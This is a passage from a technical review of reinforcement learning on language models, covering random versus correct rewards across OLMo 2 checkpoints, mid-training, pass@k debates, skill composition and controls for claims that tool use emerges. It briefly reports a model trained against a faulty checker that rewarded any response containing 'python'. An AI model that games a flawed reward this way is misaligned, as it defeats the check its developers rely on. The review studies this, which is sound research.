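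Wang and colleagues showed the match with Qwen only at 3 billion parameters. They also mid-trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but they did not run reinforcement learning at 8B, and at 1B the version with long solutions did slightly worse than the others. They chose solution sets that resemble the benchmarks. In pilot runs, sets derived from GSM8K and MATH helped more than one from ordinary web pages. This could mean that the model needs practice on the right kind of problem, or that it benefits from material close to the test questions.

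None of these experiments measured code or tool use. The first-stage mixture included about 25 billion tokens labelled as code, but Wang and colleagues did not report how often the models wrote programs, and they left a version trained on tool-assisted solutions to future work. Mid-training on 220 billion tokens of chosen data removed Llama's poor response to a reward, which had looked like a fixed property of the model family. By analogy, the rarity of Python in Llama's answers may be just as changeable. Counting the programs in these models' responses before and after reinforcement learning would be an easy way to start testing this.

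### Correct and random rewards along OLMo 2's training

*OctoThinker* compares different data after a finished pretraining run. The public OLMo 2 checkpoints instead allow researchers to apply the same reinforcement learning to one model at successive points in its training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 pretraining and 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B.

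The experiment used 1,000 arithmetic word problems generated from templates, with 200 of them held out for testing. Each training run made 500 updates, and each update used four responses to one question. The reward depended either on correctness or on a coin toss. Each checkpoint had four runs with the correctness reward and eight with the coin-toss reward. The main grading rule accepted a correct number even if the response ignored the requested format.

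| Checkpoint | Score before | Average gain, correct reward | Average gain, random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |
| 13 billion into mid-training | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 |
| 50 billion (end of mid-training) | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 |

Mao and colleagues divide the results into three stages. A "dormant" model responds to neither correct nor random rewards, a "receptive" one responds only to correct rewards, and an "autodidactic" (self-taught) one can also improve under random rewards.

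The evidence for the first two stages is strong. Checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning, but the best run with correct rewards reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% from the later one. The later checkpoint had therefore acquired something that the score before reinforcement learning did not measure. This fits the earlier estimate that models with no code in a sample of 500 responses could still differ greatly in how readily they adopt code.

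The third stage is much less clear. At 5 billion tokens, four of the eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%, so almost none of the runs gained close to the average of 26.8 points. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten at only three. The mean over all twelve was about 3.7 points, slightly less than the gain at the end of pretraining.

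The spread of outcomes did change. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or higher, while 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints did. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% at some evaluation but ended below it. Mid-training seems to have made large changes possible in both directions, which is a weaker claim than saying the model can teach itself.

#### What the scores measure

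When Mao and colleagues required the answer on a line of its own after a marker, as the prompt asked, all 15 of those high-scoring runs fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. The models were giving more correct numbers but ignoring the requested format.

The grading rule also distorts the starting scores. Some base models answer a question and then invent another, and the grading software may take its number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues graded only the text before the next question, the end-of-pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%. Many of the 79.5 points it gained from correct rewards may therefore reflect learning to stop after answering. If the trained models' average of 82.0% is comparable with the corrected start, the gain is closer to 40 points.

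The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of any one part of mid-training. OLMo 2's mid-training data include the GSM8K training questions and TinyGSM-MIND, which is related to the word-problem set in *Echo Chamber*, and both resemble the test problems. The general data mixture and the learning-rate schedule changed at the same time.

### Two models trained on the same responses

A later checkpoint may gain more because it produces better responses to learn from. Chen and colleagues explain the effect of random rewards in a similar way, arguing that a strong model produces fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them. To separate the effect of the model from that of its responses, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same responses, stored in advance.

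The researchers used the last checkpoint from pretraining and the one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint answered the training questions with its parameters frozen, and the responses were stored. Both checkpoints were then trained on each set of responses, with identical coin-toss rewards. The researchers repeated this 16 times with new responses and rewards. The last two columns of the table show the average scores before and after training. The first of these columns uses the main scoring rule, and the second counts only the text before the next question.

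| Responses written by | Model trained | Main rule | First answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5% → 3.1% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pretrained | Mid-trained | 13.5% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Mid-trained | Pretrained | 2.5% → 5.4% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5% → 27.2% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

The mid-trained model gained more from both sets of responses. The two models in each pair were trained on the same wrong answers rewarded by luck and the same right answers penalised, so response quality cannot explain the difference. Clipping cannot explain it either, because this training did not use it. Chen and colleagues' account may still apply to ordinary training, in which each model learns from its own responses, and Mao and colleagues do not claim to refute it there.

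The size of the difference is uncertain. With the pretrained model's responses, one of the 16 runs took the mid-trained model to 80.0%, and without that run its average gain would fall from 4.5 points to 0.4. Of the six statistical tests Mao and colleagues planned before the experiment, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it concerned the size of the change in either direction, not improvement. The result is stronger evidence that the mid-trained model is easier to change than that random rewards help it.

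When only the first answer counts, the pretrained model starts far ahead and gets worse, while the mid-trained model improves to 38 or 39%, slightly below the pretrained model's starting score. On this measure, random rewards may have restored an ability that early mid-training had hidden.

A change in format may explain this. Before training, 93.5% of the mid-trained model's responses contained an answer marker or a box, and afterwards only about half did. The model may have learned to write the marker before working out the answer, much as Llama-3.2-3B did with its box, and random updates may have weakened that habit. Reading the stored responses could test this guess.

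### Why the finished OLMo 2 model did not profit from random rewards

Shao and colleagues found that OLMo2-7B, the finished base model, improved substantially only when they rewarded correct answers. Results from later checkpoints largely resolve the apparent conflict between this finding and the idea that mid-training makes a model respond to random rewards. For the checkpoint at the end of mid-training, Mao and colleagues extended the test to 32 random-reward runs. The average score fell from 20.5% to 14.0%. Only three runs gained more than ten points, and 15 ended at 5% or below, so a single run would most likely show no gain.

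The training settings may also matter. For one question with G responses and fair coin-toss rewards, the average update is zero, but its variance is proportional to

(1 − 2^(1 − G)) / G

This equals 0.219 for Mao and colleagues' groups of four and 0.063 for Shao and colleagues' groups of 16. The variance also depends on how sensitive the model's response probabilities are to small changes in its parameters, so the same coin tosses can move one checkpoint more than another. Smaller groups make each update noisier, which makes both a large jump and a collapse more likely.

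The experiments on group size are inconclusive. In a comparison at three checkpoints, five of 15 runs with groups of four gained more than ten points, compared with none of 15 with groups of eight. But an earlier search over 1,224 runs found such gains about equally often with both sizes, at 11.4% and 10.9%. The formula also leaves out the optimiser, which rescales the updates. The tasks also differed, as Shao and colleagues tested on competition mathematics and Mao and colleagues on easy arithmetic.

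Not all other model families show the same pattern as OLMo 2. OLMo-3-7B, tested 100 billion tokens into mid-training, rose from 30.0% to an average of 47.7% under random rewards, with large gains in four of eight runs. SmolLM2-1.7B, from another developer, improved only under correct rewards, and only at the last of its four checkpoints. In all three families, correct rewards worked before random ones did, if random ones worked at all.

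#### Prompts without a question

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens, while testing on real ones. In one version, they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and in the other they made the whole prompt random. With the instruction, 16 of 32 runs on the last OLMo 2 checkpoint moved up or down by more than ten points, and the best run rose from about 20% to 68.5%. Without it, no run moved by more than ten points.

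Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar contrast. With the instruction, its eight runs ended between 0% and 91.5%, and four gained more than ten points. Without it, all eight stayed between 43% and 51%. The two kinds of random text also differed in other ways, such as which words they could contain, so the instruction may not fully explain the contrast.

The result shows how much an instruction can do when the rest of the prompt is meaningless. This matters for tool use because ToRL's prompt asked for programs in every training question. That request could bring out a habit of writing code that training then changes, so a rise in code use would depend on the prompt as well as the base model and the reward.

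#### Programs and facts in the prompt

The checkpoint at which rewards start to work depends on the task. Mao and colleagues gave the model eight facts about invented people and asked where somebody lived, which sometimes required combining two facts. The checkpoint at 462 billion tokens scored 3.0%, and correct rewards raised this to about 97%. The same checkpoint reached at most 8.5% on arithmetic. If this carries over to search, a base model may learn to use retrieved passages long before it can learn to calculate.

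Gains in writing programs appeared only at later checkpoints. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the runs with correct rewards from pretraining checkpoints stayed at or below 0.5%, except for one that reached 11.0%. All 16 such runs from mid-training checkpoints reached at least 16.5%. Before reinforcement learning, three of the four mid-training checkpoints solved nothing when they gave their single most likely response, so a score of zero again did not rule out an ability that training could bring out.

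Random rewards helped much less reliably. At the end of mid-training, one run in eight rose to 19.0% and the others stayed at 0.5% or below. Every prompt asked for a program, which only the grading software ran. The results therefore show whether a model can write working code on request, but not whether it would choose to write code for a maths problem or use the program's output.

### Mid-training for software engineering

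Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes closer to tool use because its developers designed the mid-training data for work on real software. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, started from the base model Qwen2.5-72B and mid-trained it on about 150 billion tokens. These came from three sources:

- about 50 billion tokens of code changes from GitHub, rearranged to match the steps of finding and fixing a bug
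- about 20 billion tokens of selected code changes that developers had submitted for review
- about 20 billion tokens of synthetic data with written-out reasoning and examples of agents interacting with software, which the model saw four times

The repeated synthetic data make up about 80 billion of the 150 billion tokens used at this stage. A base model prepared this way has been trained on a great deal of tool use before reinforcement learning begins. Yang and colleagues removed from the data every code repository that appears in their main test, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real bug reports.

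Yang and colleagues mid-trained versions of the model on 50, 100 and about 150 billion tokens, then tuned each on the same 2,000 bug-fixing examples. The share of bugs that the model fixed on its first attempt rose with each increase in tokens. They did not report running reinforcement learning on all three versions, so the results show that more mid-training gives a better starting point, but not how much reinforcement learning would then add. *OctoThinker* suggests that models with similar starting points can gain different amounts, since its checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens performed similarly before reinforcement learning but differently after it. Yang and colleagues' experiment also has no control mid-trained on the same number of ordinary tokens.

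The full model then went through instruction tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, followed by reinforcement learning. The reward for a bug fix was 1 if the changed code passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. At first, Yang and colleagues discarded problems on which all 16 attempts failed, because such problems contribute nothing to the update. They brought some back once the model could occasionally solve them. Mid-training could help by increasing the number of problems that the model solves at least once, but they did not report this number for the three budgets.

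During this reinforcement learning, the model wrote each fix in a single response and never ran anything itself. Yang and colleagues then tuned it on 5,000 publicly available examples of agents at work, so that it could work with a code repository over many turns. The resulting agent fixed 48.6% of the bugs on its first attempt. They argue that skills from the earlier stages, such as finding the faulty file and checking a fix, carried over to the agent. This is evidence that training without live tools can prepare a model to use them, but it doesn't show that an outcome reward makes tool use appear, because the final step used demonstrations.

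Yang and colleagues also cite earlier reports that agents trained directly from a general pretrained model often fail to use their tools or get stuck repeating the same actions. These failures resemble Llama's repetition in *OctoThinker*, but they occur on much longer tasks, where the agent receives a single reward after dozens of steps.

Some developers now want to use rewards during mid-training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) proposes "thinking mid-training", in which a stronger model inserts passages of reasoning into pretraining text. The model being trained learns from this text by supervised training and by reinforcement learning, with another model judging how useful its thoughts are. A base model made this way would already have been rewarded for some of its habits, so counting its tool use before the usual reinforcement learning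 would no longer separate what it learned from text from what it learned from rewards.

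## What a correct reward adds to the base model's habits

A random reward cannot teach a model which answers are right, so if training on one still raises the score, the base model presumably had the ability already. Dividing that rise by the gain from a correct reward gives a rough estimate of what share of that gain comes from the base model. The table does this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where the correct reward added 29.1 points in Shao and colleagues' experiments. It also includes two other faulty rewards and two prompt changes without training.

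| Substitute for the correct reward | Gain in points | Share of 29.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random reward | 21.4 | 74% |
| Latin placeholder prompt, no training | 19.4 | 67% |
| Python opening, no training | 15.0 | 52% |
| Format reward | 13.8 | 47% |

On these figures, about three-quarters of the gain came from the prior and a quarter from learning what is correct. That estimate holds at best for this model, test and prompt.

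### Why the shares mislead

The five shares add up to more than 300%. All five are measured from the same starting score of 49.4%, and several of the changes probably fix the same faults. A problem that becomes solvable both with the Python opening and after random-reward training counts in both rows. The overlap may be large, since the random-reward run scored almost the same at step 150 as the untrained model did with the Python opening.

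*What RL Brings to Reasoning* uses the same ratio for Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems and warns that overlapping effects need not sum to the total. GRPO raised the model's first-attempt accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, gave 13.23%, or 35% of the gain. Also replacing later tokens with the trained model's choices, wherever the two models preferred different ones, brought the total to 90.5% of the gain. These two contributions add up only because the second is measured with the first already in place, so any benefit that needs both steps is credited to whichever comes second.

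The shares also depend on when training stops. At step 150 the random reward had produced 54% of the correct reward's gain and the format reward 76%, which reverses their order in the table. The shares depend as much on the starting prompt. If gains are measured from the untrained model's 68.8% score with the Latin text, the random reward's final score of 70.8% represents only about 21% of the correct reward's gain. That comparison mixes prompts, so 21% is no better an estimate, but it shows how much the share can vary.

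A contaminated test pushes the share up. Suppose a random reward adds r points of real improvement and a correct reward adds c, and that both add m points by making memorised answers more likely. The measured share is then

(r + m) / (c + m)

With invented values of r = 3 and c = 12, the true share is 25%. If m is 17, the measured share is 20 / 29, or 69%. The formula assumes that both rewards bring out the same amount of recall, but nobody has tested this on MATH-500.

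A model can learn a lot from a reward that is often wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards, so it kept 95% of the gain. The high shares for wrong labels, which are often close to the true answers, may therefore include real learning from the reward. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, so this tolerance varies between models.

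The calculation doesn't work for models that gain almost only from correct rewards. At the end of OLMo 2's pretraining, Mao and colleagues measured average gains of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones, which makes the prior's share about 5%. Yet the same correct reward added only 0.4 points to a checkpoint from early in pretraining, so almost all of the gain that the formula credits to the reward also required pretraining. Because the gain depends on the two together, it can't be divided into a percentage for each.

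### The case that reinforcement learning does not extend ability

A more general approach is to ask whether the trained model can solve anything that the base model cannot. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the two with pass@k. If a model gives c correct answers in n attempts at a problem, the usual estimate is

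pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A problem solved once in 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.4%, a pass@128 of 50% and a pass@256 of 100%. At k = 256 it counts as much as a problem that the model solves every time.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, each paired with a version that another team had trained with GRPO and a correctness reward. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. In every comparison, the trained model led when the number of attempts, k, was small, and the base model overtook it at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

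They also ran their own training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and tested on 821 others.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
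| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

First attempts improved greatly, while pass@256 stayed level and then fell. Five other algorithms gave similar results. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model did not.

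Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones. They contrast this with distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. This agrees with the earlier calculation that demonstrations can teach a rare behaviour far faster than rewards.

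### What pass@k can and cannot show

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems on GSM8K. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, it had one for five of six, with one unclear case left out. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, and it cannot explain the programming results, where a solution must pass a set of tests.

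A deeper objection is that a base model would eventually write any solution given enough attempts, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic numbers. But then whether a base model "cannot solve" a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in two. The base model would succeed only 2.5% of the time with 256 attempts, so training seems to have added a new ability, but it would almost certainly succeed with 100,000, which makes training look like better use of an ability the model already had.

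The trained model's pass@k can also fall because its responses become more alike. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 16 responses from the Qwen3-4B base model had 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model's had 3.2. The two models had nearly the same pass@256, at 61.64% for the base model and 61.40% for the trained one. A hybrid that generated text with the base model but used the trained model's token at about 4% of positions reached 67.50%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The trained model had apparently learned useful choices but also lost variety, so its pass@256 understates what it learned. The paper does not claim that training created new solutions, because the hybrid runs both models at every step.

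Yue and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt strong claims of emergence in tool use, but they did not test tools. Their models answered in one turn and received no feedback before the reward. They suggest that several rounds of interaction with an environment might produce the new experience that this training lacks.

### Changing the prior on purpose

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation, which made it easy to measure how often each model produced it before reinforcement learning. They also tuned copies of each model on examples that included the quotation, to raise that starting rate.

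| Model | Rate before | After training | Raised rate before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The reward here was all or nothing, like an outcome reward. The comparison within each row is good causal evidence that the starting rate matters, because the model and the reward stay the same. The difference between starting at 0.48% and at 3.52% also fits the two-strategy calculation, in which a rare behaviour's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its share. Other things being equal, the behaviour would at first grow about 50 times more slowly from 0.48% than from 3.52%.

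Clay and colleagues then tried a dense reward, which gives partial credit. On the quotation task, credit for near matches took Qwen3-1.7B to almost 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME 2025 problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Before this training, the model got the answer, 117, in 3.92% of its attempts. An outcome reward raised this to 10.2%. A reward that also gave credit for five intermediate steps, with another language model as the judge, raised it to 92.2%. Some of the resulting solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

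They present this as evidence against Yue and colleagues, arguing that a good enough reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. The data support a weaker claim, because a model that succeeds 3.92% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, so by the pass@k standard it could already solve the problem. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the answer, it scored 0% and stayed there under both rewards, although it recovered many of the intermediate steps under the dense reward. Because the model was trained and tested on the same problem, it is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to others.

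The more useful result for tool use is that the all-or-nothing reward fails when the model's starting success rate is low. Claims that tool use emerges rest on experiments that reward only the outcome, so a developer who also rewards valid calls or intermediate steps is running a different experiment.

### Evidence of new skills

The clearest case of a new behaviour is still the letter-string experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues. Their model learned shortcuts that its pretraining data did not contain, then solved problems it had failed 1,024 times. Most other evidence is about models combining skills they already have separately.

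Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and produced tree shapes not seen in training. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and kept struggling with some lopsided ones. Park, Kaur and Arora argue that pass@k misses this kind of progress.

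Other experiments found much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but nearly always failed when a problem required both. Scores stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct could combine programming skills after training, though its scores also stayed near zero on problems with an unfamiliar kind of solution. The paper's explanation is that programs can be joined part by part, while a mathematical proof may need a new idea to connect its parts. If that is right, tool use through code may be one of the easier settings for combining skills.

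The choice of training tasks explains some of the disagreement. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports on models trained on pairs of linked problems, where solving the second requires the answer to the first, and tested on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.39% on the chains after this training, compared with 40.27% after ordinary training on single problems. The models in *OMEGA*, by contrast, never practised the combination that the test required.

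Practice on combined tasks is not enough if the model never succeeds at them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rewarded models on chains of three to five of their puzzles with made-up symbols. Models improved substantially if they had seen chains of two during instruction tuning, but not at all if they had seen only single puzzles. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar failure on chains of four text transformations. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. Supervised training on combined examples brought them to 40% to 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to between 50% and 61%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that Yuan and colleagues saw reinforcement learning combine skills that a model held separately. How much prior experience of the combination a model needs is still in dispute.

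### Four parts of tool use

Using a tool well requires several abilities, and the evidence differs for each.

Whether a model calls a tool at all depends mainly on its prior, together with the prompt. Random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write code almost every time, whereas the models that wrote none before training never began to. A reward can strengthen even a harmful calling habit if the habit is common enough at the start. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a faulty checker accepted any response containing "python". First-attempt accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The damage from such errors depended on how often the trigger appeared before training, multiplied by the advantage it gave.

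Knowing when to use a habit seems to depend more on the correct reward. The trained Qwen3-4B model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Inserting "Wait" into the base model's responses by a fixed rule cut its accuracy from 10.00% to 4.48%. The extra "Wait"s helped only where the trained model put them. This evidence is about reflection, but the same may hold for code.

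The ability to write a valid call also seems to come largely from earlier training, at least for Python. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote useful programs as soon as an opening sentence prompted it to, and OLMo 2 learned to write short programs reliably only when it started from its mid-training checkpoints. The reward then reduces errors, as in ToRL, where programs failed less often as training went on. For search, the prompt supplies the format, and small base models improved most when the reward gave credit for following it.

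There is less evidence on how models learn to use the results that tools return. Search-R1's models answered more questions correctly when they trained with search, so they must have learned to use at least some of the retrieved passages. But a base model may already be able to answer from a passage. OLMo 2 learned to combine facts in the prompt at a checkpoint where it could barely learn arithmetic, which suggests that pretraining supplies this ability early and that a correct reward brings it out. No tool study measured how well the model used results it had requested before reinforcement learning began. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) extends its findings to agents that must pass the output of one call to the next, and recommends training on whole workflows instead of single calls, but this is an inference from other tasks.

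The reward's effect is clearest when tool calls do not help. Qwen2.5-7B stopped searching when its search engine returned random passages, and the correct reward also made it use less code when its programs did worse than its prose. In both cases the reward only had to reduce a behaviour the model already showed.

### Controls that would support a claim of emergence

A study that claims an outcome reward made tool use emerge would need at least six controls:

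1. Code share before training. The researchers should run the untrained model with the training prompt and a working interpreter, and count the programs that actually run. If 500 responses contain none, the true share could still be about 0.6%. With 3,000 responses, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Clay and colleagues' results suggest that differences on this scale can decide whether training succeeds.
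2. A prompt-only baseline. The untrained model should have the same tool and a choice of several prompts, including one that asks for programs. The gain from training should count from the best of these, chosen on questions outside the test set.
3. A random-reward run with the same tool, questions and settings. None of the six tool studies included one. The questions need to match because Clay and colleagues found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on 100 maths problems. On 10,000 varied chat prompts, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. Their two sets differ in both size and subject, so it is unclear which mattered.
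4. Several seeds for every reward. If random rewards transform one run in three, a trial with three seeds would miss the effect about 30% of the time, and one with eight seeds about 4% of the time. Reporting only the best run would exaggerate the effect, because one run can end far above the average, as in Mao and colleagues' test with stored responses.
5. A test newer than the model. A year's two AIME exams have only 30 questions between them, so several new competitions or freshly generated problems would give a more reliable score. They should include problems where a program helps, or the test may miss a real improvement in tool use.
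6. A second family with a low prior. Olmo 3, with its public training data, would be a good candidate if its code share turns out to be low. If executed code became common there under correct rewards and stayed rare under random ones, the prior alone would be a poor explanation.

Even a study with all six could not show that the starting share was exactly zero. A claim of emergence in the strong sense should therefore include the number of responses sampled, for example that the untrained model ran no programs in 3,000 responses.
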